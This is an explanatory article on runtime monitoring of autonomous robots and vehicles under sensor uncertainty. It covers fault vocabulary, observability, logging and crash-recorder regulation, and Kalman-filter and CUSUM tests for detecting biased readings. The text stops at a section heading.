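# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems with uncertain sensors

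## What a runtime monitor is and what it has to judge

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system, such as a robot, car, aircraft or satellite, while it operates and reports whether a stated property holds. The property can be anything an engineer can specify precisely enough for a computer to check, such as a minimum battery charge or a maximum speed near a school. Some monitors are old and very simple. A watchdog timer, for example, is a circuit that restarts a computer when the computer stops sending it a regular pulse. Machines that steer themselves among people need more elaborate monitors, which usually have to use the same imperfect sensors as the machines themselves.

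A delivery robot, for example, might drive along pavements at walking pace and have to stay at least 2 metres from people. It carries a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and sensors that count the turns of its wheels. A monitor for this rule only has to compare the robot's distance from the nearest person with 2 metres, so most of the difficulty lies in estimating that distance from the sensor readings.

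### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test such a robot at length before release, but they cannot test it in every condition it will meet. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the problem to the learned models that find pedestrians in camera images. Developers train these models on examples instead of programming them, so no document specifies where a model stops being reliable. The inputs have so many dimensions that nobody can validate the whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the system is designed for. A model can also return a wrong answer with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor warning of errors.

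Long experience on the road does not close the gap either. Waymo had logged more than 100 million driverless miles by December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests built up into a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. The procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

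A monitor adds a check on the current run, under its actual conditions. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, points out that this works even without a model of the system. But a monitor checks only the properties that someone thought to write. One that checked whether each Waymo car drove correctly at dark signals would probably have reported nothing wrong that Saturday, whereas one that checked the waiting time for a confirmation against a limit might have raised an alarm early.

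Runtime monitoring still requires testing. Engineers have to decide how low a confidence score, or how small a distance margin, should trigger an alarm, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a formal specification alone cannot supply these thresholds. They come from tests, so they are empirical and carry no formal guarantee. A threshold tuned on dry summer pavements may be wrong in snow.

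### The monitoring loop

*Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) describes monitoring as a cycle of extracting information from a running system, evaluating it against a property and triggering a recovery if necessary. On the delivery robot, instrumentation (code that copies selected signals out of the running system) sends the monitor new readings several times a second. These readings, in time order, form a trace. The monitor compares the trace with a specification, which is the rule stated precisely enough to compute. Here the specification is that d(t) ≥ 2 metres at every moment t, where d(t) is the distance to the nearest person. The monitor then issues a verdict, and the robot carries on, slows down or stops, which changes the next readings.

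Bollig's monitors give one of three verdicts: true if the property holds in every run that fits the observations so far, false if it fails in every such run, and unknown otherwise. Even with perfect sensors, the verdict is often unknown. If the robot comes within 1.5 metres of someone, the verdict is false, because nothing later in the trip can undo the violation. But after twenty minutes of faultless driving, the verdict is still unknown, because the robot could violate the rule in the next minute.

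Other monitors output a number. The tool in *SENTIL* (2026) returns robustness scores. In the simplest case, a score is the margin by which a trace satisfies or breaks a rule. If the rule requires a distance of at least 2 metres, a closest approach of 2.6 metres would score 0.6. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates risk, which is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of future steps.

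Computing verdicts fast enough is no longer much of an obstacle. During a two-hour deployment on an autonomous vehicle, *SENTIL* ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and evaluated 60 safety specifications 612,000 times, each time within a deadline of 11.76 milliseconds. Those figures don't show whether the signals matched the world. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for monitors that trigger before the safety margin runs out, with an allowance for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and half a second passes between a laser return and the start of braking, it covers 0.75 metres in between, so an alarm at exactly 2 metres comes too late.

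### Origins in control engineering and software

Control engineers have long compared measurements with the predictions of a mathematical model. They call the difference the residual, and a large one suggests a fault. *Fault-Diagnosis-Aware Adaptive Policy Switching for Robust Map-Free Mobile Robot Navigation* outlines the classical scheme, in which the system detects a fault, isolates it (identifies the faulty part) and adjusts its control to compensate. Computer designers developed related ideas for hardware. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined redundancy with error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system.

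Runtime verification of software got its name from a 2001 workshop. In early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu checked running programs against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The method complements model checking, which explores all the behaviours of a system model in advance.

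A software monitor can usually rely on its input, because a program either opened a file or did not. Monitors for robots often treat sensor readings as equally reliable. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data, including TeSSLa, Striver and Copilot, do not explicitly account for measurement uncertainty, so a verdict can look more certain than it is.

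### Faults, errors, failures and anomalies

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error, and it can lie outside the system or inside it, like a scratch on the lidar's window. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as when the robot's software records a distance of 2.6 metres for a person who is 1.7 metres away. A failure is the wrong behaviour that results, such as when the robot rolls past the person inside the 2-metre limit. The sequence can stop early. The scratch has no effect until someone stands in the affected direction, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. A monitor that catches an error in time can prevent the failure.

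A system in a degraded state still runs but can no longer do everything its safety depends on. A delivery robot with a failed lidar can still drive, steer and detect people with its camera, but it has lost its best way of measuring their distance. The 2004 taxonomy uses "degraded mode" slightly differently, for a system that still offers some of its services after a partial failure. Under that definition the robot might not count as degraded, since it still delivers its parcels on time.

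An anomaly is an observation that departs from expectation, whether or not it is dangerous. A monitor can often detect only anomalies. *An Open-Source Wireless Sensor Node Platform with Active Node-Level Reliability* notes, quoting earlier work by Ni and colleagues, that without a trusted record of the truth, "fault" can only mean a deviation from the expected model. Many deviations are harmless. In *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that plans a path it has never taken and arrives in about the usual time.

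Harmless but unusual events can outnumber real anomalies. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) lists 148 events from two satellite missions that operators regarded as anomalies and 690 that were rare but planned or expected, such as manoeuvres and calibrations. No algorithm in the benchmark could explicitly tell the two groups apart. Sometimes the signal alone doesn't contain enough information to do so. For example, a reset is routine if ground control commanded it but alarming otherwise. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike a learned model's training data, has a related weakness. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good scores at this task can give a false impression of safety.

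A dangerous error can look normal. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was descending towards Amsterdam on autopilot when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, jumped from 1,950 feet to −8. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then cut thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing. The crash killed nine people. Dekker (2023) notes that no failure flag, warning or light in the cockpit indicated the altimeter problem. Cutting thrust is an ordinary step in a landing, but here it was deadly because the height reading was wrong.

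In November 2023 the driverless-taxi operator Cruise recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles because, as the US road-safety regulator NHTSA records, a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the software chose its response from features of the collision such as the place of impact and the perceived severity. The cars pulled over after many collisions, so the manoeuvre alone did not indicate that the software had misjudged one.

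### How readings depart from the truth

Sensor uncertainty is the gap between what a sensor reports and the true quantity. On the delivery robot, with made-up but plausible numbers, it could take these forms:

- Noise is random scatter. A person stands still at 2.00 metres, and the lidar returns 2.03, then 1.98, then 2.01.
- Bias is a constant offset. If a mechanic has mounted the lidar 5 centimetres further back than the software assumes, every distance from the robot's front comes out 5 centimetres too long.
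- Drift is an error that changes slowly. As the tyres wear, each turn of a wheel covers less ground than the software assumes. Once the wheels are 1% too small, the robot's estimate of how far it has travelled is about 5 metres out after 500 metres.
- Delay makes a correct reading stale. If an image takes 0.2 seconds to process, someone who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second is already 0.3 metres closer.
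- Loss leaves no reading at all, as when a very dark coat reflects too little laser light. In satellite telemetry, Kotowski and colleagues attribute gaps to idle states and communication problems.
- Misinterpretation can happen to a perfectly sharp image. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that developers trained in summer and that then meets people in winter clothes.

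These problems need different remedies. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces the noise to a tenth but does not change the 5-centimetre bias. A backup sensor can replace a defective camera, but Ferreira and colleagues rule it out as a remedy for the problem with winter clothes.

Some of this uncertainty comes from chance and some from ignorance, and more information reduces only the ignorance. Because of chance, nobody can predict the noise in the lidar's next reading, however well they know the device, or be sure whether a pedestrian will step left. The misplaced lidar's offset is uncertain only because of ignorance, since it is a fixed number that someone could find with a tape measure.

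Skurka and colleagues build this distinction into their models. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a system moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations. Such a model might use a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian turns towards the robot in the next second, which represents chance. Their interval version might use a range from 0.05 to 0.3, whose width represents uncertainty about how pedestrians behave on this street. More data narrow the interval but do not remove the chance that a pedestrian turns. The monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow, so wider intervals make it more cautious.

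### Rules about the world, evidence from sensors

The 2-metre rule concerns the real distance between robot and person, and no signal inside the robot carries that distance. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) puts the general situation in two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t))

o(t) = g(x(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the true state at time t. For the robot, this is its own position and speed and those of everyone nearby. The control command is u(t), the observation is o(t), and v(t) and w(t) are random disturbances in the motion and the sensing, respectively. The safety rule is a condition on x, but the monitor receives only o.

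Engineers bridge the gap by translating the objective into a condition that the sensors can check. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, an industrial robot must not collide with a human, so the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. This works because the laser signal is directly relevant to the objective. The same approach works badly for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. The laser does not distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. The delivery robot has the same problem. Its lidar gives good distances to objects it cannot identify, while its camera detects people but gives poor distances.

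Some information never reaches the monitor. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) gives the example of a sensor that detects dry roads but cannot tell an icy road from off-road ground. Bollig constructs an extreme case in which a system's faulty and fault-free runs produce identical observations, so no monitor could tell them apart.

Even when the observations carry information, the best possible monitor can make mistakes. Skurka and colleagues consider a plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The rule sets a minimum distance, but the monitor has only the vehicles' perceived positions. They define an ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error, and note that it can still misjudge a risk, because the risk depends on states and the monitor has only observations.

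Suppose the robot's distance estimate can be wrong by up to 0.15 metres. If the estimate is 2.40 metres, the true distance is at least 2.25, and the robot is following the rule. If the estimate is 1.80, the true distance is at most 1.95, and the robot is violating it. If the estimate is 2.10, the true distance could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.25, so the verdict has to be "unknown". A monitor that raises an alarm on every unknown is called sound, because it never misses a violation as long as the 0.15-metre bound holds. But it also raises false alarms, which are warnings without a real problem, for people who stand 2.1 metres away. A monitor that ignores unknowns avoids these false alarms, but it will sometimes let the robot pass someone at 1.95 metres without a warning, which is a missed alarm. If a badly mounted lidar pushes the real error past 0.15 metres, the sound monitor loses its guarantee,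 possibly without any sign of it in the readings.

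## What can be learned from a running system's signals and records

Observability is how well someone can work out a system's internal state from its signals and records. Control engineers have used the word since Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960, and they call a system observable if its outputs over some period determine its hidden state. Software engineers use the word more loosely and call a program observable if its logs and measurements let them explain what it did. A short calculation from the control engineers' theory shows why a badly mounted lidar can give readings that look normal.

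### The rank test

Suppose that n numbers describe a system's state, that they change by a fixed linear rule, and that each sensor reports a weighted sum of them, without noise:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the list of hidden numbers and y the list of readings. The matrix A carries the state forward by one step, and each row of C holds the weights for one sensor. The first set of readings is then C x(0), the next is CA x(0), the one after that CA² x(0), and so on. Stacking these matrices on top of each other gives the observability matrix, in which semicolons separate the blocks of rows:

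O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The readings determine the starting state if and only if O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. The stack can stop at the power n − 1 because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers already included. So if n rounds of readings don't determine the starting state, more rounds won't either.

Take a delivery robot that stands still in a corridor, at an unknown distance p from the end wall. Its lidar measures that distance with an unknown constant bias b. The state is (p, b), so n is 2. Neither number changes, so A is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it is. The lidar reads p + b, so C = [1 1] and

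O = [1 1; 1 1]

The two rows are identical, so the rank is 1. A reading of 10.05 metres fits a robot at 10.00 metres with a bias of 5 centimetres as well as it fits a robot at 10.05 metres with no bias, and later readings only repeat the same equation.

Adding a sensor that reads p directly, such as a downward camera that recognises distance marks on the floor, changes C to [1 1; 1 0], which already has rank 2. If the camera reads 10.00 metres, subtracting that from the original sensor's reading gives a bias of 0.05 metres.

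This works only because the example assumes the camera has no bias. If the camera has an unknown bias c, there are three unknowns and only two independent equations, and subtraction gives b − c. Driving doesn't separate position from bias either. If a robot has only the lidar and moves at an unknown constant speed v, the rows for (p, v, b) are [1 0 1], [1 1 1] and [1 2 1], which have rank 2. The changes between readings give the speed, but the readings determine only the sum p + b, not position and bias separately.

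The test also does not account for noise. If lidar and floor camera readings each scatter by 2 centimetres, the difference between a single pair scatters by about 2.8 centimetres, more than half the bias the test should measure. Averaging a hundred independent pairs reduces the scatter to about 0.3 centimetres. At ten pairs a second, that takes ten seconds, which is fine for a parked robot but too slow for tracking a person walking past.

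### Explaining an event from its records

Suppose the robot stops outside a bakery for 40 seconds and its developers want to know why. They have metrics, which are numbers sampled at regular intervals, and logs, which are messages about single events. They may also have traces in the software engineering sense, which is narrower than a monitor's trace. Each of these follows one piece of work, such as one camera image, through the modules that process it. The metrics show that the image rate fell from 30 a second to 4. A log message shows that the route planner was waiting for a fresh image, and the trace of one image shows that it spent 900 milliseconds queueing for the pedestrian detector. Together these records explain the stop. The drop in image rate alone would not, because it could just as easily have been caused by a loose cable.

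Logs can be ambiguous in the same way, although no rank test exists for them. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury's survey of monitoring with unreliable traces, *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (2023), gives the example of a program that logs "Error reading resource" for both disk and network failures. A monitor checking that every disk failure stops the program may then report violations that never happened. The survey also describes cases where a rule concerns two values separately but the log holds only their sum, as with the lidar's p + b. This can happen when someone checks a new rule against a log made for another purpose. Developers therefore limit what they can find out later when they choose which signals to record.

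### Choosing the signals

Developers can add instrumentation to a program's source code or to its compiled form. Taleb and colleagues note that monitors now also draw on system logs, network traffic and physical sensors. On the delivery robot, developers might tap these signals:

- Raw sensor data, such as images and laser returns, show whether a person was visible at all. They also let developers rerun the same scene through a newer detector.
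- Confidence values show whether the detector found the person easily or only just.
- Module health covers temperatures, error codes and processing times.
- Plans, such as the intended path for the next three seconds, show what the software expected to happen.
- Commands show when the software ordered the brakes to act. If the wheels slowed much later, the brakes are suspect.
- The software version shows which program made the decision, which matters when a fleet gets updates every few weeks.

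If developers record only a robot's commands, they can see that it braked late but not whether the camera, the detector or the planner caused the delay. Recording each module's input and output helps them narrow down the cause.

Developers often write log statements by hand, and many relevant statements are missing, according to Taleb and colleagues. The severity labels are also unreliable. If a developer labels a lost laser return as "info" and the robot keeps only messages marked "warning" or higher, the event never reaches the monitor.

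### Clocks and heartbeats

Each record needs a time stamp from the moment of measurement, because its arrival time includes any wait in a queue. When the camera and the lidar run on separate computers, their clocks also have to agree. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose 20 microseconds per second, which adds up to 50 milliseconds in about 42 minutes. If the robot and a pedestrian approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second, the distance between them changes by 15 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. If the monitor allows for a distance error of 15 centimetres, this clock error alone would reach that limit.

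Computers usually correct this by exchanging messages. The camera's computer sends a message at time t1 on its own clock, and the lidar's computer receives it at t2 and replies at t3 on its clock. The reply arrives at t4 on the camera's clock. The lidar's clock is then ahead by

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

If t1 to t4 are 0, 42, 43 and 5 milliseconds, the offset is (42 + 38) / 2 = 40 milliseconds. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds longer than the outward message, t4 is 9 and the result is 38 milliseconds, an error of 2 milliseconds, or half the difference in travel time.

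The monitor must also detect when a module goes silent. A heartbeat is a short message that a module sends at a fixed interval. If the interval is 100 milliseconds, for example, the monitor might report the module as down after three missed beats. But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running. A camera driver can keep sending heartbeats while delivering the same frozen image. The monitor would catch this if the camera numbered its images and the monitor checked that their pixels change, since even real images of a blank wall differ slightly from one another.

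### Why the robot cannot keep everything

One colour camera that records 30 images a second at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel produces about 187 megabytes a second, or 5.4 terabytes in an eight-hour shift. A lidar that measures 300,000 points a second at 16 bytes each adds about 138 gigabytes over the same shift. Four wheel sensors that each send an 8-byte number a hundred times a second add only 92 megabytes, which the robot can easily store.

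Compressing the video to a fiftieth of its size leaves about 108 gigabytes per shift. Uploading that over a mobile connection of 10 megabits a second would take almost 24 hours, by which time the robot would have worked its next shift. Compression also discards fine detail that may have influenced the detector.

The usual solution is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new record overwrites the oldest. The robot then always holds the most recent data, for example the last 30 seconds. When a trigger occurs, such as a collision or an emergency stop, the robot copies the preceding seconds to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more. A compressed clip from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after takes up about 52 megabytes, so ten clips a day take up roughly half a gigabyte.

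Triggers save only events that the robot's software detects. If the software estimates that a person is 2.6 metres away when the real distance is 1.7 metres, the robot doesn't brake, no recording is triggered, and the buffer overwrites the evidence within half a minute. Saving some clips at random times gives developers a chance of finding such errors. Saving a random 1% of the shift would take up about another gigabyte.

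### How events go missing or arrive imprecise

Most runtime verification methods assume a complete and exact trace. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the effect of a small loss with the rule that every event a must be followed immediately by b. On the robot, a could be "person within 3 metres" and b "slow down". If the slow-down record is lost, the monitor reports a violation that never occurred. If the record of the person is lost instead, the monitor misses a real failure to slow down.

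The survey distinguishes eight kinds of damage, according to what the monitor knows about it. The examples here apply them to the delivery robot.

| What the monitor knows | Example on the robot |
|---|---|
| One event is missing at a known place | Message 4,071 arrives straight after message 4,069 |
| An event is invalid | A distance record fails its checksum, a test for altered data |
| Events are missing, but not how many | A link drops and returns, and its messages carry no numbers |
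| Nothing, although events are missing | A filter removes a relevant "info" message |
| Nothing, although an event is wrong | A memory error turns 1.7 metres into 2.7, with no checksum |
| An event is one of a known set | The distance is 2.10 metres, give or take 0.15 |
| An event may or may not have happened | A detector is unsure whether it saw a person |
| Two events happened in an unknown order | A sighting and a brake command share one time stamp |

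Nearly all the methods in the survey deal with damage that the monitor knows about. Message numbers and checksums are therefore worth the few bytes they add, since they let the monitor detect many losses it would otherwise miss.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict despite a visible gap in the records. For example, a rule might require the robot to eventually move again after every stop. If the robot is moving when the records resume, every stop before or during the gap satisfies the rule. The 2-metre rule has to hold at every moment, so a gap normally leaves the verdict "unknown", but limits on speed can sometimes show that the rule was kept. If the nearest person was 10 metres away before a one-second gap, and the two can approach each other at no more than 6.5 metres per second, they stayed at least 3.5 metres apart, provided nobody was hidden in a doorway.

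Age and surroundings make sensors less accurate, and radio links drop messages. The way a recorder stores its data can also obscure the order of events. The survey describes a recorder for medical devices that saves its data in frames, each with one update of a value x and up to four updates of a value y. The record does not show whether x changed before, between or after the changes in y. If a robot stored one brake command and four distances per frame, its record would also fail to show whether it braked before or after a person came close.

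Engineers cause some losses on purpose. In a scheme by Joshi and colleagues, a media player's instrumentation reports at most a fixed number of events per interval and replaces any others with a marker, which shows where information is missing. Another scheme stops monitoring selected events, for as short a time as possible, to stay within a limit on computing load. On a delivery robot, that load would probably peak in crowds, when the 2-metre rule matters most, so a safety monitor needs a reserved share of the processor. For later analysis, a method by Arnold and colleagues looks more suitable because it keeps every event for some objects and none for the others. On the robot, this would give developers the whole encounter with one pedestrian in ten, rather than a tenth of each encounter.

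### Recorders that rules require

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. This raises the number of samples of each signal from about 10 to about 200. After petitions against the rule, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change and set it to phase in from 1 September 2028. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, it applies to a quarter of the relevant new vehicles in the first year and to all of them from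 September 2031.

Regulators require a separate data storage system for automated driving to show whether the software or a person was driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists 17 occurrences that a fully automated vehicle must record, including switching the driving system on or off, requests to a remote operator, detected collisions, failures and manoeuvres that bring the vehicle to a safe stop. For each, the vehicle stores the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The regulation recommends room for 2,500 time stamps, to cover about six months of use. At perhaps 100 bytes an entry, these would take up a quarter of a megabyte, far less than one uncompressed camera image.

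Such entries are more useful for determining responsibility than for finding out what the car perceived. Times need only be accurate to within one second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14 metres. When several entries share a time stamp, the record must show their order, so investigators can tell whether a safe-stop manoeuvre began before or after a collision. But the required entries don't include images or distances to other road users. For one of the recalled Cruise cars, they would show the collision and the pull-over manoeuvre but not the sensor data behind the decision to pull over.

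A new UN regulation, adopted in June, would go further by requiring a data storage system in every automated vehicle (UN News, 2026). It is not yet in force, but will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to the notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The *DSSAD guidance document*, from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes two layers of data. The vehicle logs events such as leaving its operational design domain, and around a trigger such as a collision it also records its own motion and sensor information over time. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a correction to the draft, in which the working group agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after.

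The choice of triggers is contentious. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group was still clarifying in March 2026 what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety. Until it decides, a car that narrowly misses a cyclist may leave no detailed record. Manufacturers object to sensitive triggers. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the associations of vehicle makers and their suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger too many recordings to store over several months. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026) warns that excessive recording would increase cloud costs.

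Both associations represent companies that would pay for the recorders, but the point about triggers is fair. With eight cameras like the delivery robot's, a 14-second clip takes about 420 megabytes. One clip a month costs almost nothing to store, but twenty a day would fill a terabyte in about four months. Unless the recorder protects important clips, clips of harmless braking could also overwrite the record of a real collision. The cost objection is much weaker if the vehicle saves images only after a collision.

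### What logging costs in timing and privacy

Logging takes time from the system it observes. Taleb and colleagues list event extraction, rule evaluation, and interference when the monitor and the program share resources as sources of overhead. Suppose the robot's control program must issue a command every 50 milliseconds and needs 40 milliseconds for its calculations. A log entry that takes 2 milliseconds fits in the remaining time. But if a nearly full memory card once takes 80 milliseconds to store an entry, the command comes late and the robot rolls about 12 centimetres further in the meantime. Developers avoid this by copying entries into memory and letting a separate, low-priority program write them to the card. If that program falls behind, it should drop entries and mark the gap. Removing the logging just before release is also risky, because the released program then has different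 timing from the tested version.

The loss of privacy falls largely on people who never agreed to take part, since a delivery robot films everyone it passes. Rules for crash recorders avoid much of this problem by limiting what is recorded or released. The UN regulation excludes the vehicle's identity and location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Under the European Commission's approach, when investigators read out an automated vehicle's entries together with its crash data, the output replaces dates and clock times with the number of seconds between each entry and the crash trigger. This preserves the order of events and the gaps between them, but investigators can no longer match the output with street camera footage or a weather report by time alone.

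Other ways of protecting privacy damage the evidence more directly. One method in the survey adds random noise to each value before publication. The average distance between robots and pedestrians would hardly change, but noise of half a metre could turn a safe pass at 2.3 metres into an apparent violation, or hide a real one at 1.7 metres. The robot could also store only what its detector found, such as "person, 2.6 metres", and delete the image. That protects the passer-by, but if the person was actually 1.7 metres away, the developers no longer have the image that could have shown the error.

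## Testing sensor readings against predictions

A monitor can often detect a bad reading without knowing the true value, because it can predict roughly what the sensor should report next. Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a lamp post at 1.5 metres per second, and its camera estimates the distance ten times a second. If the last estimate was 10.15 metres, the next reading should be close to 10 metres. A reading of 10.9 metres looks suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how accurate the camera and the prediction usually are.

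### Scoring a residual

The Kalman filter keeps track of both. It holds an estimate together with its variance (the square of its standard deviation) and revises them with every reading. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the equations for any number of sensors. For a single distance, they reduce to four steps:

1. Predict the reading. The wheel sensors show that the robot has moved 0.15 metres, so the predicted distance is 10.15 − 0.15 = 10.0 metres.
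2. Calculate the variance S of the reading around that prediction. S = P + Q + R, where P is the variance of the last estimate, Q is what the movement adds and R is the camera's noise. With P = 0.0089, Q = 0.0011 and R = 0.08 square metres, S is 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.
3. Score the residual. The camera measures 10.9 metres, so the residual r is 0.9 metres, and r²/S = 0.81/0.09 = 9.
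4. Correct the estimate. The filter moves it towards the reading by the fraction K = (P + Q)/S. Here K is 1/9, so the new estimate is 10.1 metres.

If the model is right and the noise follows a normal distribution, the scores follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Only 1% of healthy readings then score above 6.63. A monitor with that threshold raises an alarm at a score of 9, and at any residual beyond 0.77 metres.

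When several numbers arrive together, the same test works with matrices and a higher threshold. *FusionCore* (Kharwar, 2026) describes an open-source program that combines a robot's GPS, wheel and motion sensors. Its default thresholds are 10.83 for a heading angle and 16.27 for a three-dimensional GPS position, and both correspond to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A GPS reading that was 500 metres off scored 60,505 on this test.

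Many filters skip the correction in step 4 when a reading fails the test, which is called gating. This protects the estimate but distorts any statistics that engineers later compute from the accepted readings (*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, 2025). Healthy scores average 1 without a gate, but with a gate at 6.63 the accepted ones average 0.92. If the real scatter is twice what the filter assumes, the average should be 4, but the accepted scores average only about 1.8, so the problem looks much smaller than it is. A monitor should therefore also count the rejections.

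### Small errors that persist

Suppose the camera has come loose and all its distances are 0.2 metres too long. A residual of 0.2 metres scores only 0.44. With the usual noise added, about 2.9% of readings exceed the threshold instead of 1%, and each alarm looks like one from a correctly mounted camera. The test discards the most useful evidence, that the residuals tend to fall on the same side of zero.

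One remedy is to average recent residuals, as *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) does with a sliding window. The average of 25 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.06 metres, so an average of 0.2 metres scores 11. But the engineer has to choose the window length in advance, and a window long enough to detect a small bias is slow to detect a larger one.

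The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids a fixed window. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces it to a 1954 article by E. S. Page. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total:

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + r(n)/√S − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm when its running total C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the total down when the sensor is healthy, and the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. According to Bourazas, the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. A bias of 0.2 metres is 0.67 standard deviations, so k is 0.33. With this bias, the total rises by about 0.33 per reading on average, so a limit of 5 triggers an alarm after about 15 readings, or 1.5 seconds. A second total with the signs reversed detects distance readings that are too short.

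Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, feed the squared score into the sum instead. One sum can cover several sensors and errors in both directions, but it loses the sign of the error. A bias of 0.2 metres raises the average squared score from 1 to 1.44, an increase of only about 0.3 of that score's standard deviation, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

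They also consider an attacker who controls the readings and wants to avoid alarms. Such an attacker could hold every residual at 0.76 metres indefinitely without triggering the single-reading test. The signed CUSUM above would eventually raise an alarm for any constant residual of more than about 0.1 metres.

### When the filter absorbs the bias

The figure of 15 readings is based on predictions that stay correct. In an ordinary Kalman filter, the predictions become biased too, because each one starts from an estimate that earlier biased readings have shifted.

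With K = 1/9, the first biased reading moves the estimate by about 2 centimetres on average, so the next residual averages 18 centimetres instead of 20. Each further reading reduces the average residual by another ninth, to about 10 centimetres after 6 readings and 2 after 20. The CUSUM total rises to an average of about 1, far below the limit of 5, and then falls. From then on, the robot's estimate is 20 centimetres too long, but its residuals look normal.

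Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, shows that in general, for the filters used in weather forecasting, the average residual equals the sensor's bias minus the forecast's bias, once the forecast is converted to the quantity the sensor measures. In the robot's simpler case, with one directly measured quantity and unbiased movement data, Bach's equations imply that the two biases become equal in the long run, so the average residual is zero.

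This is the same ambiguity as in the rank test, where a lidar facing a wall could determine only the sum of distance and bias. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends adding the bias to the filter's list of unknowns, but this works only if another measurement separates the two. FusionCore estimates bias this way for the gyroscope, which measures how fast the robot turns. In Kharwar's example, the filter found a bias of 8 milliradians per second within 40 seconds. Uncorrected, that bias would have put the heading off by 55 degrees after two minutes.

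Another option is to predict for a few seconds from the wheel sensors alone, without camera corrections. The bias then stays visible in the residuals, but each wheel slip also shifts all the residuals that follow. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) notes that residuals from methods other than the Kalman filter are typically correlated over time, which makes it hard to set a threshold. The Kalman filter's constant corrections keep successive residuals independent but also hide the bias.

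Accumulating residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, is most useful for detecting slow drifts. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes attackers who send fake satellite signals to shift a vehicle's estimated position gradually. An earlier method that accumulated residuals took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres wrong, and another method took 3 minutes.

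### False alarms against delay

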